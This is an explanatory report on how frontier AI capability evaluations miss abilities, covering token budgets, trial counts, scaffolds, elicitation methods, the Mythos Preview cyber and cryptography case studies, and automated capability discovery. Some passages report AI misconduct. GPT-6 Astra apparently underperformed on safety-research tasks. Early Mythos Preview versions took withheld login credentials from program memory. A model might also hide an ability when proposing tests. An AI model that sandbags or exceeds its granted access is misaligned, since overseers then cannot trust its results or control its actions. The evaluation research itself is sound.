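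Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where extra submissions added 25.2 points when the model was told whether it was right and 9.3 when it wasn't. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong answer. That scoring is reasonable for attacks on software, because an attacker can see whether an attack worked, but it is too generous for advice that a user can't check.

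The researchers used compaction in every trial on the main benchmarks, so their results give no separate figure for what it added.

### Why newer models and longer tasks lose most

McFadyen and colleagues compared models task by task on six benchmarks to find out what had improved between generations. Newer models could solve more tasks on all six, and on most of them the newly solved tasks tended to be harder. Newer models also solved tasks more consistently on every benchmark except HealthBench, but they used fewer tokens per solved task on only four of the six.

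A small token budget hides much of this progress because it is enough for easier tasks, which older models can often solve too, but not for the harder ones that only newer models would finish. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving at relatively small budgets, while later models generally kept improving with larger ones.

Harder tasks need more tokens largely because they involve more work. AISI compared the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any tested agent had used to solve it, across 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks. Tasks that take a person a minute typically required thousands of tokens, and tasks that take an hour required millions. The relationship was noisy, and AISI has tested it only in these two fields. *Think Fast* (2026) gives a similar estimate for reasoning tokens, with tasks that took people ten times as long using about 15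 times as many.

The attack in The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model that AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every trial at 10 million tokens would have recorded zero completions both for a model that could carry out the whole attack with a larger budget and for one that could not.

The token budget also affects estimates of how fast models are improving. AISI measures a model's 80% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the strongest models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14. Among models released over the previous year, the upward trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

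The 14-hour estimate is rough. AISI had earlier said that the longest task in this collection was 12 hours long, and reported that two of the newest models solved the longest tasks nearly every time, even with 2.5 million tokens. Evaluators would need longer tasks to find these models' limits. AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the collection.

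### How a token limit can reverse the order of tests

A short first test can rank capabilities wrongly because a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. Suppose that, given enough tokens, a model can find flaws in small programs in 50% of trials and take over a simulated company network in 70%. Every successful flaw-finding trial finishes within 2 million tokens, but only a tenth of the successful network attacks do. A first test limited to 2 million tokens per trial would give scores of 50% and 7%. An evaluator who followed up the highest scores first would leave the network attack until last, although the model is better at it and it could do more harm.

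The evaluator can spot this problem by recording why each trial ended. In the example, 93% of the network trials would have stopped at the limit, so the 7% score shows very little about the model's ability. McFadyen and colleagues found that when models received no feedback, 34.5% of TerminalBench trials used up the whole budget, compared with 5.8% on FrontierMath and none on HealthBench. Nearly all the other trials ended because the model kept giving essentially the same answer.

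Another check is whether the score was still rising near the limit. An evaluator can calculate this from trials already run, by counting as failures all those that had not succeeded by half the limit. The rate of improvement is:

gain per tenfold increase = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

If a model scores 20% at 5 million tokens and 23% at 10 million, its score is rising by about 10 percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens (3 / log10(2)). McFadyen and colleagues treated a rate below 1 point as a sign that the score had levelled off. This check can mislead if the model knows its budget, because it may rush to submit an answer as it runs out of tokens.

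A larger token budget does not always change the result. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), a researcher worried that 8 million tokens were too few for Claude Opus 4.5 and reran the software tasks with 32 million. The preliminary estimate of the model's time horizon barely changed.

Where larger token budgets help, each further gain takes more tokens. AISI found that every doubling of the budget added about the same number of points on its cyber tasks. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports that four agent systems kept improving from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, but that later gains were no better than a constant number of points per doubling. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

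A few long trials can still be affordable. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI paid about $10 per trial on average and never more than $60. At the average price, two long trials for each of 40 capabilities would cost $800. If the model succeeded in 30% of such trials, two trials would give a 51% chance of at least one success. An evaluator could add a couple of long trials on the hardest tasks to a cheap screen, although newer models and other kinds of task may cost more.

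Irregular, which worked with AISI on the March study, suggests judging budgets by cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost usually falls as the budget grows, then rises once the extra tokens go mainly to attempts that would fail anyway. AISI recommends looking for the low point to avoid overspending.

The budget that needs the fewest tokens per success can be a poor choice for a safety test. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If every trial used its whole budget, the smaller budget would take 40 million tokens per success and the larger one about 167 million. But the smaller budget hides most of the model's ability, which matters if a well-funded attacker could pay for the larger one.

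### Undocumented limits

People who read a published score often cannot tell whether a token limit held it down. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 sources that reported results on their five main benchmarks, including model developers' reports, research papers and leaderboards:

| Limit or setting | Sources that did not state it, out of 61 |
|---|---|
| Maximum number of turns | 57 |
| Maximum cost | 57 |
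| Time limit | 47 |
| Token budget | 42 |
| Trials per task | 34 |
| Submissions per trial | 28 |

Some of these evaluations may have had no limit of a particular kind, but an evaluator needs to know that too to compare a new model's score with an older published one. Otherwise, a larger budget could look like an improvement in the model, or a smaller one could hide a real improvement.

### Too few attempts

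Even with a generous budget, a few trials can miss something the model does only occasionally. If a behaviour appears with probability *p* in each of *N* independent trials, the chance of missing it altogether is (1 − *p*)^*N*, which follows from the earlier formula for repeated attempts. For a behaviour that appears 2% of the time, this chance is about 90% in 5 trials (0.98⁵) and about 5% in 150.

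Five failures in a row are weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, because a model that succeeds 45% of the time would still fail all five trials about 5% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing a rare behaviour at least once, an evaluator needs roughly 3/*p* trials, where *p* is the probability that the behaviour appears in a single trial. That means about 30 trials if it appears 10% of the time, and 300 if it appears 1% of the time.

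Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, measured how much a few trials can miss. They gave two small models 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark. Each model answered every prompt 5 times, then 150 times in a separate run. Another AI model marked each answer as safe or unsafe.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
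| Unsafe answers, 5 trials | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe answers, 150 trials | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with any unsafe answer, 5 trials | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with any unsafe answer, 150 trials | 1,554 | 290 |

With more trials, the number of prompts that produced an unsafe answer from Qwen doubled, but the average rate of unsafe answers barely changed. Five trials per prompt, or 28,470 answers in total, were enough to estimate the average well but too few to identify the prompts that only occasionally led to an unsafe answer. An evaluator who saw a stable average might wrongly conclude that further trials would reveal nothing new.

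The researchers then tried to predict which prompts needed more trials. Qwen had given only safe answers to 4,923 prompts in the first five trials, but 790 of these produced an unsafe answer in the longer run. A statistical model trained on the short-run results for other prompts ranked these 4,923 by their wording and meaning. The top 10% contained 201 of the 790 hidden failures, or 25.4%. Choosing the same number of prompts at random would have found about 79. The method found 18.7% of Gemma's hidden failures with the same share of the follow-up budget.

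For Qwen, a simpler method did almost as well as the statistical model. Ranking prompts by how closely they resembled ones that had already failed found 2.40 times as many hidden failures as random choice, compared with the statistical model's 2.54 times. With both methods, about three-quarters of the hidden failures were outside the top 10% of prompts in the ranking.

Some of those failures may have been marking errors. The AI grader agreed with a human on only 80% of a sample of 200 answers. With 150 trials per prompt, a grader that wrongly marked just 0.1% of safe answers as unsafe would flag about 14% of harmless prompts at least once.

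The study measured unsafe answers from small models, so it does not show how often short tests miss capabilities in frontier models. An evaluator could try the same idea with capabilities by giving more trials to unsolved tasks that resemble solved ones. This should work best where a program can verify success, such as when an agent has to retrieve a hidden string.

Requiring more than one success makes misses more likely. McFadyen and colleagues counted a model as capable of a task only if it solved the task in at least two trials, which guards against lucky guesses. A model with a 20% chance of success on each trial would meet that standard in five trials only 26% of the time. If a dangerous task is almost impossible to complete by luck, one verified success is enough to justify a closer look.

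### More trials or longer ones

An evaluator with a fixed token budget has to choose between a few long trials and many short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared one trial that used the whole budget with ten that each used a tenth of it, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded.

| Benchmark | One long trial | Ten short trials | Total budget at which ten trials became better |
|---|---|---|---|
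| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 million to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 million to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 million to 30 million |

On questions the model can answer without tools, splitting the budget across several short trials helps even when the total budget is small. On tasks that require tools and many steps, ten short trials did worse than one long trial until the total budget was very large. Splitting also helped newer models less, and on FrontierMath three of them did better with a single long trial. A low-budget first test should therefore repeat short questions several times but run each long agentic task once at reasonable length before repeating it.

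### Poor scaffolds and missing fine-tuning

A poor scaffold can hold a model back even when the model has plenty of tokens and attempts. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on the two easier levels of the GAIA benchmark. The first scaffold was a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. The second had the model write a plan before carrying it out, and the third divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater.

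On the harder of the two levels, Claude Opus 4.7's score varied by 28 percentage points depending on the scaffold, after Starace excluded trials affected by a software fault. Counting those trials as failures reduced the gap to 14 points. Opus gained more from the structured scaffolds on these tasks than Anthropic's two smaller models did, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. GPT-5.5's scores differed by only 6 points across scaffolds.

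The simple loop used a different web browser tool from the other two scaffolds, which may explain part of the gap. Starace also switched off the models' extended reasoning, which might otherwise have made up for the lack of a planning step.

METR found much smaller differences when it compared commercial scaffolds with its own general ones. It tested Claude Opus 4.5 with Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 with OpenAI's Codex, because sceptics thought that such heavily engineered products should beat METR's scaffolds. METR's earlier tests had suggested that they probably would not, and neither product produced a statistically significant improvement in the new tests. Both products are designed for use with a person checking the work, and GPT-5 often ended its trials by offering to do more, although there was no user to reply.

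Together, the two studies suggest that an evaluator should try more than one scaffold but does not need the most elaborate one. Trying two quite different scaffolds on a few tasks, then using the better one for the rest, would catch the largest gaps with little extra testing.

Further training can reveal abilities that no scaffold will reveal. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, an essay by a former OpenAI employee, argues that developers should fine-tune a model for each dangerous task they test, to see how capable someone could make it at that task. The essay found that only OpenAI had committed to this, and found limited evidence that OpenAI was doing it. Fine-tuning a model for every capability on a screening list is too expensive. It is most relevant when a developer plans to publish the weights or fears that someone might steal them, because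 others could then do the same training.

### Refusals and deliberate underperformance

Counting outright refusals misses partial ones. A model may do half of a task and suggest that someone else finish it, or describe the steps without carrying them out. A program that checks only the final result marks both as ordinary failures, so evaluators have to read some of the transcripts to find them.

A model can also perform below its ability without disclosing it. Zvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes a November 2026 OpenAI finding that, on matched coding tasks, Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as capabilities research. The gap was still 5 points after OpenAI excluded explicit refusals, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report.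 OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was trying to hide its abilities, and excessive caution may explain the result. Evaluators could look for similar gaps by giving a model the same task under two descriptions.

### How METR sorts failures

In 2024, METR published guidelines for deciding which failures evaluators should try to fix. The goal was to measure what a model could do after moderate further improvement, without evaluators having to make every improvement themselves.

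Evaluators began with basic elicitation. They trained the model to follow instructions and use tools, gave it the best scaffold available, and checked that it was no worse at simple agent skills than earlier models. They then ran it on practice tasks and sorted the remaining failures by how easy they were to fix.

| Type of failure | Example | What evaluators should do |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious, with an easy fix that works on any task | A bug cuts off the instructions, or the model refuses | Fix it and run the task again, continue from that point, or count the trial as a success |
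| Real, with no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Try to fix it on the practice tasks, but let it count as a failure in the final test |
| Tradeoff, with a fix that could cause problems on other tasks | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or try to fix it on the practice tasks |

Evaluators repeated this process until they had removed the spurious failures and dealt with the main causes of the others. They then ran a separate set of test tasks, which reduced the risk of designing a scaffold that worked only on tasks they had already seen. An outside reviewer could read the transcripts and check whether each remaining failure was in the right category.

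Counting a spurious failure as a success makes false negatives less likely but can overstate a model's ability. A model that refuses a task might have failed it anyway, so rerunning the task without the refusal gives better evidence. METR called its recommendations informed guesses because it had not yet used them in a full evaluation or confirmed that failures fall naturally into these groups.

METR still follows the main parts of this procedure. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first use a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures. They then run each test task six times, for about 1,000 trials in all. Afterwards, they look for trials in which the model cheated and check whether it had enough tokens.

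The trials could in theory finish in about a day, but METR often has to restart them because of broken tasks and software faults, and the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks. An evaluator with only a few days could do a small version of the first stage by running a few practice tasks for each capability, reading the failures and fixing the obvious faults before starting the screen.

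## How unexpected capabilities have come to light

A screening test covers only the capabilities on its list, so evaluators need some idea of how often important capabilities turn up that aren't on it. In some past cases, a longer list would have helped. In others, evaluators had already listed the capability but needed a better prompt, a harder test or a much larger budget.

### Two early surprises in GPT-3

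OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, such as three English words with their French translations, without further training. OpenAI discovered this itself. According to Gwern's *GPT-3*, a collection of early findings about the model, the paper that introduced GPT-3 measured its performance with and without examples on a wide range of tasks. A broad set of tests was therefore enough to show the ability.

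Users discovered that GPT-3 did better when it worked through a problem in steps. In July 2020, about two months after the GPT-3 paper, programmers with early access and players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3, noticed that the model failed most simple multiplication problems. Gwern reports that it could solve them if the user wrote a fictional dialogue in which a character worked through the steps. In a discussion under *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, an early post on the technique, one user described almost quitting several times before finding prompts that worked. Academic groups later rediscovered the method, and a 2022 paper made it famous as chain-of-thought prompting.

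OpenAI had already tested GPT-3 on arithmetic, and the model scored low because of how OpenAI asked the questions. A longer list of capabilities to test would not have helped here.

### Claude Mythos Preview and hacking

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave access only to selected partners, largely because the model was so good at hacking. It could find unknown flaws in software and write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to crash a system or take control of it. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to do this. They attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomous work.

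The first signs were general too. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), early results during training suggested that the model would be very capable overall. The company held a 24-hour safety review before giving staff wide access to an early version on 24 February. Over the next six weeks, before the announcement, a small team had the model search real software for flaws. They gave it a program's source code and a one-paragraph request to find a vulnerability. They ran many copies in parallel, each starting from a different file.

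The team turned to real software because most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy for the model. It solved all 35 problems that the company ran from Cybench, a set of hacking-competition challenges, in all ten trials. After the announcement, academic researchers released two harder benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports the model's results on both. The table compares the model with Anthropic's previous best.

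| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: reproducing known flaws, 1,507 tasks | 67% | 83% |
| Open-source programs: minor crashes, about 7,000 starting points | About 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Open-source programs: complete takeovers, same runs | 0 | 10 |
| ExploitGym: working exploits, 898 flaws | 15 | 157 |
| ExploitBench: running any chosen code, 41 browser flaws | 0 | 21 |
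| Firefox: working exploits | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 |

The new model's lead over the earlier model was largest on tests that required a finished attack. It scored 16 points higher on CyberGym, which requires only a crash. In open-source programs, it caused roughly twice as many minor crashes as the earlier model and achieved ten complete takeovers, up from none.

A smaller version of the open-source test could easily have missed those takeovers. If Anthropic had tried 100 random starting points instead of 7,000, the chance of including any of the ten would have been about 13%, and with 1,000 it would have been about 79%. The 100 runs would also have produced only about eight minor crashes, compared with about four for the older model, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

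Mythos Preview's attacks were less varied than the Firefox result suggests. In Anthropic's formal version of the test, with 250 trials, nearly every successful run used the same two bugs. When the company removed them, Mythos Preview still beat the older models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better without the two bugs, perhaps because it had been spending its trials on them: they looked promising, but it couldn't exploit them.

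Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and put Mythos Preview's ability to develop exploits about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the same trend. Some people had thought the two models were equally good, partly because several benchmarks were too easy to show a difference between them. Some testers had also used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was much weaker than the one partners received in April.

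Epoch AI found less evidence of a jump in the ability to find flaws. In May, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 organisations was 262% above the 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use, so higher spending may explain much of the rise. The model found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of networking software that other AI tools had already scanned, and raised four false alarms. Every benchmark for finding flaws in source code was already too easy to show whether there had been a jump.

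Every large developer already had cyberattack on its list, so a broad screen would have pointed to the right domain, but it would have understated the change unless it included long or difficult tasks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* similarly reports continued improvement on short hacking challenges but significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps.

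### The attack on HAWK

The same model's most surprising result, an attack on HAWK, came from a much more expensive search. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message, and is meant to resist attacks by quantum computers. An international team that includes Leiden University staff developed it, according to the university's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years in a US government contest for new standards. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview then found a much better attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000.

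HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would allow an attack, but had not shown whether anyone could find one in HAWK. The model found one, which cut the expected work of recovering a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers intended.

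Several copies of the model worked on the problem together, with access to research papers and mathematical software. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible before another found a way to use it. The researcher in charge was not an expert in lattices and mostly gave advice on organising the work. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that the attack used known tools more thoroughly and required no fundamentally new mathematics.

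Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, more than three months after its staff began using the model, and published it on 28 July. A cheap screen would not have found the attack. In the earlier budget example, the cost of the search would have covered screening about 90 capabilities once. Anthropic does not say how many other searches found nothing, so nobody can calculate the chance that another $100,000 would produce a similar result.

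A broad screen might still have shown that the model was worth testing on cryptography. In *CryptanalysisBench*, Fluri, Shafran and colleagues (2026) asked five models to break 191 real cryptographic schemes. They counted a scheme as broken if a model produced a working attack in either of two runs. Where they knew of no practical attack on a scheme, they also tested weakened versions of it. The strongest model was Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview.

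| Schemes | Other four models | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical attack already known | 65% to 76% | 86% |
| No practical attack known, easiest weakened version | 14% to 22% | 36% |
| No practical attack known, hardest weakened version | 7% to 9% | 17% |
| No practical attack known, full strength | 4% to 7% | 9% |

In the full-strength results, the five models broke 14 schemes in total. This is less alarming than it looks, because ten of the attacks relied on programming errors in the sample code and only two exploited a flaw in the design itself.

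The failures were also informative. On most of the unsolved schemes with known attacks, the model identified the right weakness but ran out of budget before it had working code. An evaluator who read those transcripts would have good reason to try again with more time. Safeguards in GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 blocked the tasks, so those models could not be screened.

A short trial can be misleading, as another of Anthropic's searches shows. The company asked Mythos Preview to improve attacks on weakened versions of AES, the most widely used encryption standard. The first runs ended with output claiming that there was nothing easy to find. A researcher replied that models tend to assume the problem is impossible and need a lot of prompting, and later sent several more messages urging the model to look for something new. The model eventually found an attack on 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds that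 was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, though still far too slow to use.

By then the model had written about a billion tokens. Two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct, much longer than the model took to find it. The attack on HAWK was easier to check because anyone could run it and see whether it recovered a key.

### Discovery through use

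In April 2026, soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, an outside user, the journalist Kelsey Piper, found that it had an unexpected ability to identify who wrote an unpublished text. Piper's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* describes a routine test of new models, pasting in unpublished writing and asking who wrote it. Opus 4.7 named Piper from 125 words of a draft column. ChatGPT and Gemini guessed other writers, according to a passage by Piper quoted in Techdirt's *The Risks Of Anonymity In The Age Of Generative AI*. FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 was the first model to get all of Piper's examples right.

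Other people soon repeated the experiment. On 18 April, Stevens reported in *Claude knows who you are* (2026) that the model could reliably identify even a very minor internet writer. But Piper acknowledged that a political column narrows the range of likely authors. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) also reports that Claude could not identify people who had published nothing under their real names.

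Researchers already knew about a closely related ability. Schneier's *LLM-Assisted Deanonymization* (2 March 2026) had drawn attention to a study in which AI agents identified the people behind anonymous posts. The agents inferred where someone lived, what they did and what interested them, then searched the web for a match. Gwern's *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory* lists many other reports on identifying authors, and one on working out where a photograph was taken.

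A broad screen would have revealed this ability if anyone had included a test for it. Testing twenty passages, at 500 tokens each including the answers, would cost about 10 cents at $10 per million tokens. Two or three correct answers would be strong evidence, because a random guess almost never names the right author. Piper had given earlier models the same test, which made the change easy to notice.

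A company's own use of a model can also reveal unexpected capabilities. While working on tasks for Anthropic's staff, early versions of Mythos Preview searched the memory of running programs and obtained login details that the company had withheld. Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents of various kinds during internal use, nearly all with early versions. Its automated behaviour tests had not shown how serious the problem could be because they could not imitate long sessions on networked computers well, so adding more short tests would probably not have helped.

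### Do capabilities appear suddenly?

The value of a broad screen depends partly on whether new capabilities can be predicted. Ganguli and colleagues argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that developers can predict how a larger model's average error in predicting text will fall, but not which specific abilities it will have. The same year, Wei and colleagues called abilities "emergent" if they are absent in smaller models but present in larger ones. On that definition, evaluators could not have predicted these abilities just by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

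Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps come from the scoring rule. In the earlier example of a ten-step cyberattack, a large gain on every step barely changed the score for the full attack. That score would rise quickly only once the model was good at every step, and that rise could look like a sudden new ability.

Small tests can make a jump look even sharper, because a model that succeeds only rarely will often score zero.

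The results for Mythos Preview partly support both sides. Complete takeovers of open-source programs appeared suddenly, but the older model could already cause minor crashes. ExploitBench measures such partial progress by dividing an exploit into 16 abilities that a program checks separately. Still, an attacker usually needs a complete exploit, so the all-or-nothing score is closer to the actual danger, even if it exaggerates how suddenly the skill developed.

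There were also earlier warnings. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy research group IAPS, notes that Opus 4.6 had already made a notable jump in February. Zvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, sees no break in the trend given the model's size and the time that had passed, but agrees that Mythos's hacking skills had become dangerous. Even if progress is gradual, a forecast can predict a capability too late. A developer that had used Epoch AI's trend line to decide when it would need safeguards would have been about seven months behind.

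### Forecasting specific abilities

Two recent studies of small models suggest that some sudden changes are real, but that evaluators may be able to predict them. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examined models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, comparing ten training runs for each size that began from different random values. Some abilities appeared abruptly and at random, when a model learned which parts of the earlier text to use for a task. Evaluators therefore can't assume that two models trained with the same recipe have the same abilities at the same stage of training.

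*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) looked inside models for an early sign that they would learn to copy, meaning to continue a random sequence they had already seen once. Copying depends on an internal component that keeps track of the previous token. After about 1 billion tokens of training, the models could barely copy, but the component's score was already about ten times its starting level. By the next saved version, at about 2 billion tokens, copying was well established.

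In four of the five groups of models, the internal sign gave an earlier warning than the model's overall prediction error, even though the researchers set the alarm level for that error with hindsight. Their preregistered forecast was wrong, as the internal sign came earlier and the overall error was a better warning than they had expected.

To use this method, evaluators have to know which component develops before the ability. Researchers have identified that component for copying, but not yet established an equivalent for writing exploits or breaking a signature scheme. Evaluators also have to check the model often enough during training. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), which studies the order in which larger models acquire skills, used saved versions roughly 20 billion tokens apart. Checks that far apart would have missed both the change in copying and the warning before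 it.

### How wide the first screen should be

If capabilities can appear suddenly, evaluators should test each new model on the whole list, including tasks that every earlier model failed. If most jumps come from the scoring rule, it makes more sense to spend money on partial-credit scoring for the most dangerous capabilities, which shows progress before a model can complete the full task. Evaluators can do some of both without settling the dispute, because a few short questions on every capability cost very little.

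Neither approach helps with an ability that nobody has listed. Author identification is the only case here in which a longer list would have been the main remedy. Unlisted abilities may be a bigger problem than this suggests, because somebody noticed all of the capabilities discussed here, and people are more likely to notice an ability they already test for. Evaluators can widen the list cheaply by collecting unusual tests from users like Piper and repeating them on every new model, or by having AI models generate tests.

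## Automated search for capabilities nobody has listed

Evaluators can use one AI model to write tests for another, and so try thousands of ideas that no person had time to think of. Some of these methods start with almost nothing, while others start from a subject such as mathematics, the results of an existing benchmark, or an older model. Many look for failures more than for new abilities, which limits what evaluators can learn from them about danger.

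### How one model explores another

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, call the exploring model the scientist and the model under test the subject. One model can play both roles. The scientist writes task families, which are small groups of tasks that measure the same ability. Each family is a short program containing the tasks, the instructions for the subject and a way to score the answers. The search then runs in a loop:

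1. The software keeps an archive of all the task families found so far, starting with trivial ones such as repeating a greeting. In each round, it shows the scientist a random selection from the archive.
2. The scientist proposes a new family, writes the code and checks it for errors. It also looks at how easily the subject solves the tasks and adjusts the difficulty.
3. The software finds the most similar families in the archive by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The scientist then discards the proposal unless it is "interestingly new" compared with those families.
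4. The subject attempts the tasks several times, reasoning step by step.
5. A program scores tasks that have a single right answer, and GPT-4o grades the rest. If the subject succeeds consistently, the family counts as a capability. If it fails consistently, the family counts as a failure.

After the last round, the software groups similar families into clusters. The scientist writes a report that describes each cluster and picks out surprising successes and failures.

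The search is broad mainly because of the archive and the filter. Without them, a model asked 5,000 separate times for an interesting test would probably suggest many of the same puzzles repeatedly.

### What the search found in GPT-4o

With GPT-4o as both scientist and subject, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new task families in 25 clusters, including puzzles, programming, advanced mathematics, creative writing and legal interpretation. Each task cost about 10 cents to create, so the search cost about $130 if that price covers only the families that passed the filter, or about $500 if it covers every proposal.

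GPT-4o solved a 17-clue logic puzzle that the researchers could not find online. It also failed some tasks that look trivial. For example, when told to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and change "dog" to "cat", it left "dog" unchanged.

About 20% of proposals were still passing the filter at the end of the search, compared with 27% (1,330 out of 5,000) over the whole run. If the scientist had been running out of ideas, the rate would have been close to zero, because nearly every proposal would have resembled something in the archive. At 20%, another 1,000 rounds would have added about 200 families.

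A new kind of word puzzle also counts as new, so this does not mean the search would have found another 200 important abilities. Even a rate of zero would show only that this scientist had run out of ideas, since a different scientist might have more.

### How far to trust the scores

Lu and colleagues asked people to check the tasks and the automatic scores. The participants judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. If that rate holds for the whole archive, about 100 of the 1,330 families are faulty.

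The automatic scores had an F1 score of 0.86 when compared with people's judgements. F1 combines the share of answers marked correct that really were correct with the share of correct answers that the grader recognised. For example, if people consider 100 answers correct, and the grader accepts 90 of them plus 20 wrong answers, its F1 is 2 × 90 / (110 + 100), or 0.86. The real grader also tended to be too generous, and it agreed with people less on the tasks they rated very difficult.

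One of the researchers' examples shows how a faulty task can look like a discovery. They present GPT-4o's description of a solid object, based on three flat views, as surprisingly good spatial reasoning. But two of the views conflict. The front view shows a 4-unit square with a 3-unit triangle on top, which makes the object 7 units tall, while the side view gives its height as 5. GPT-4o described a pyramid and did not mention the conflict.

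Errors like this matter most when real surprises are rare. Suppose the subject attempts 1,000 very hard tasks and truly solves 10. A grader that recognises 90% of correct answers and wrongly accepts 10% of the others would report 9 real successes and 99 false ones, so only about one in twelve reported successes would be real. Evaluators can reduce this problem by prioritising tasks that a program can check. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026), which uses a similar search, tells its scientist to write code that computes the correct answer for mathematical and programming tasks.

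### The explorer limits the search

When Lu and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the subject but used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scientist, the search produced 2,873 new task families, more than twice as many as before, in 46 clusters. They covered most of the areas GPT-4o had explored as the scientist and added stranger ones, such as designing a language for a species that communicates by echolocation. Some of the increase may come from more lenient filtering, because the scientist model also filters out task families that aren't new.

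Repeating the search with the same scientist gave similar results. This consistency is useful for comparing models, but it means more runs with one scientist do little to widen the search. An evaluator who can afford two searches should use a scientist from a different developer for each.

A model can propose tasks it cannot solve. For example, a weak model can specify a difficult program and write a test for it. But it is much less likely to propose tasks in a field it knows little about. The strongest model available for proposing tasks may be the new model itself, but if it hides an ability, it could also avoid proposing tests for that ability. Safeguards could stop a commercial model from writing tasks about weapons or hacking.

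### Choosing the next topic

Once a search has produced a long list of topics, evaluators still have to decide which to test thoroughly. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli, 2025) presents a method, Active Learning for Capability Evaluation, that tests some topics and estimates the model's scores on the rest.

A scientist model divides a field into areas, such as algebra, and each area into capabilities, such as factoring polynomials. It writes about a hundred problems with solutions for each capability, and a separate check filters out problems whose solutions seem wrong. The software turns each capability's description into an embedding of 512 numbers, then reduces the embedding to two numbers, which place the capability on a map. Capabilities with similar descriptions should be close together.

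A Gaussian process, a statistical method for estimating an unknown curve or surface from a few measurements, then predicts the score at every untested point. It also gives the uncertainty of each prediction. The basic assumption is that nearby points have similar scores. If *m* is the expected average score and *v* is the variance of scores around it, then:

predicted score = *m* + **k**ᵀ**K**⁻¹(**s** − *m*)

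variance of the prediction = *v* − **k**ᵀ**K**⁻¹**k**

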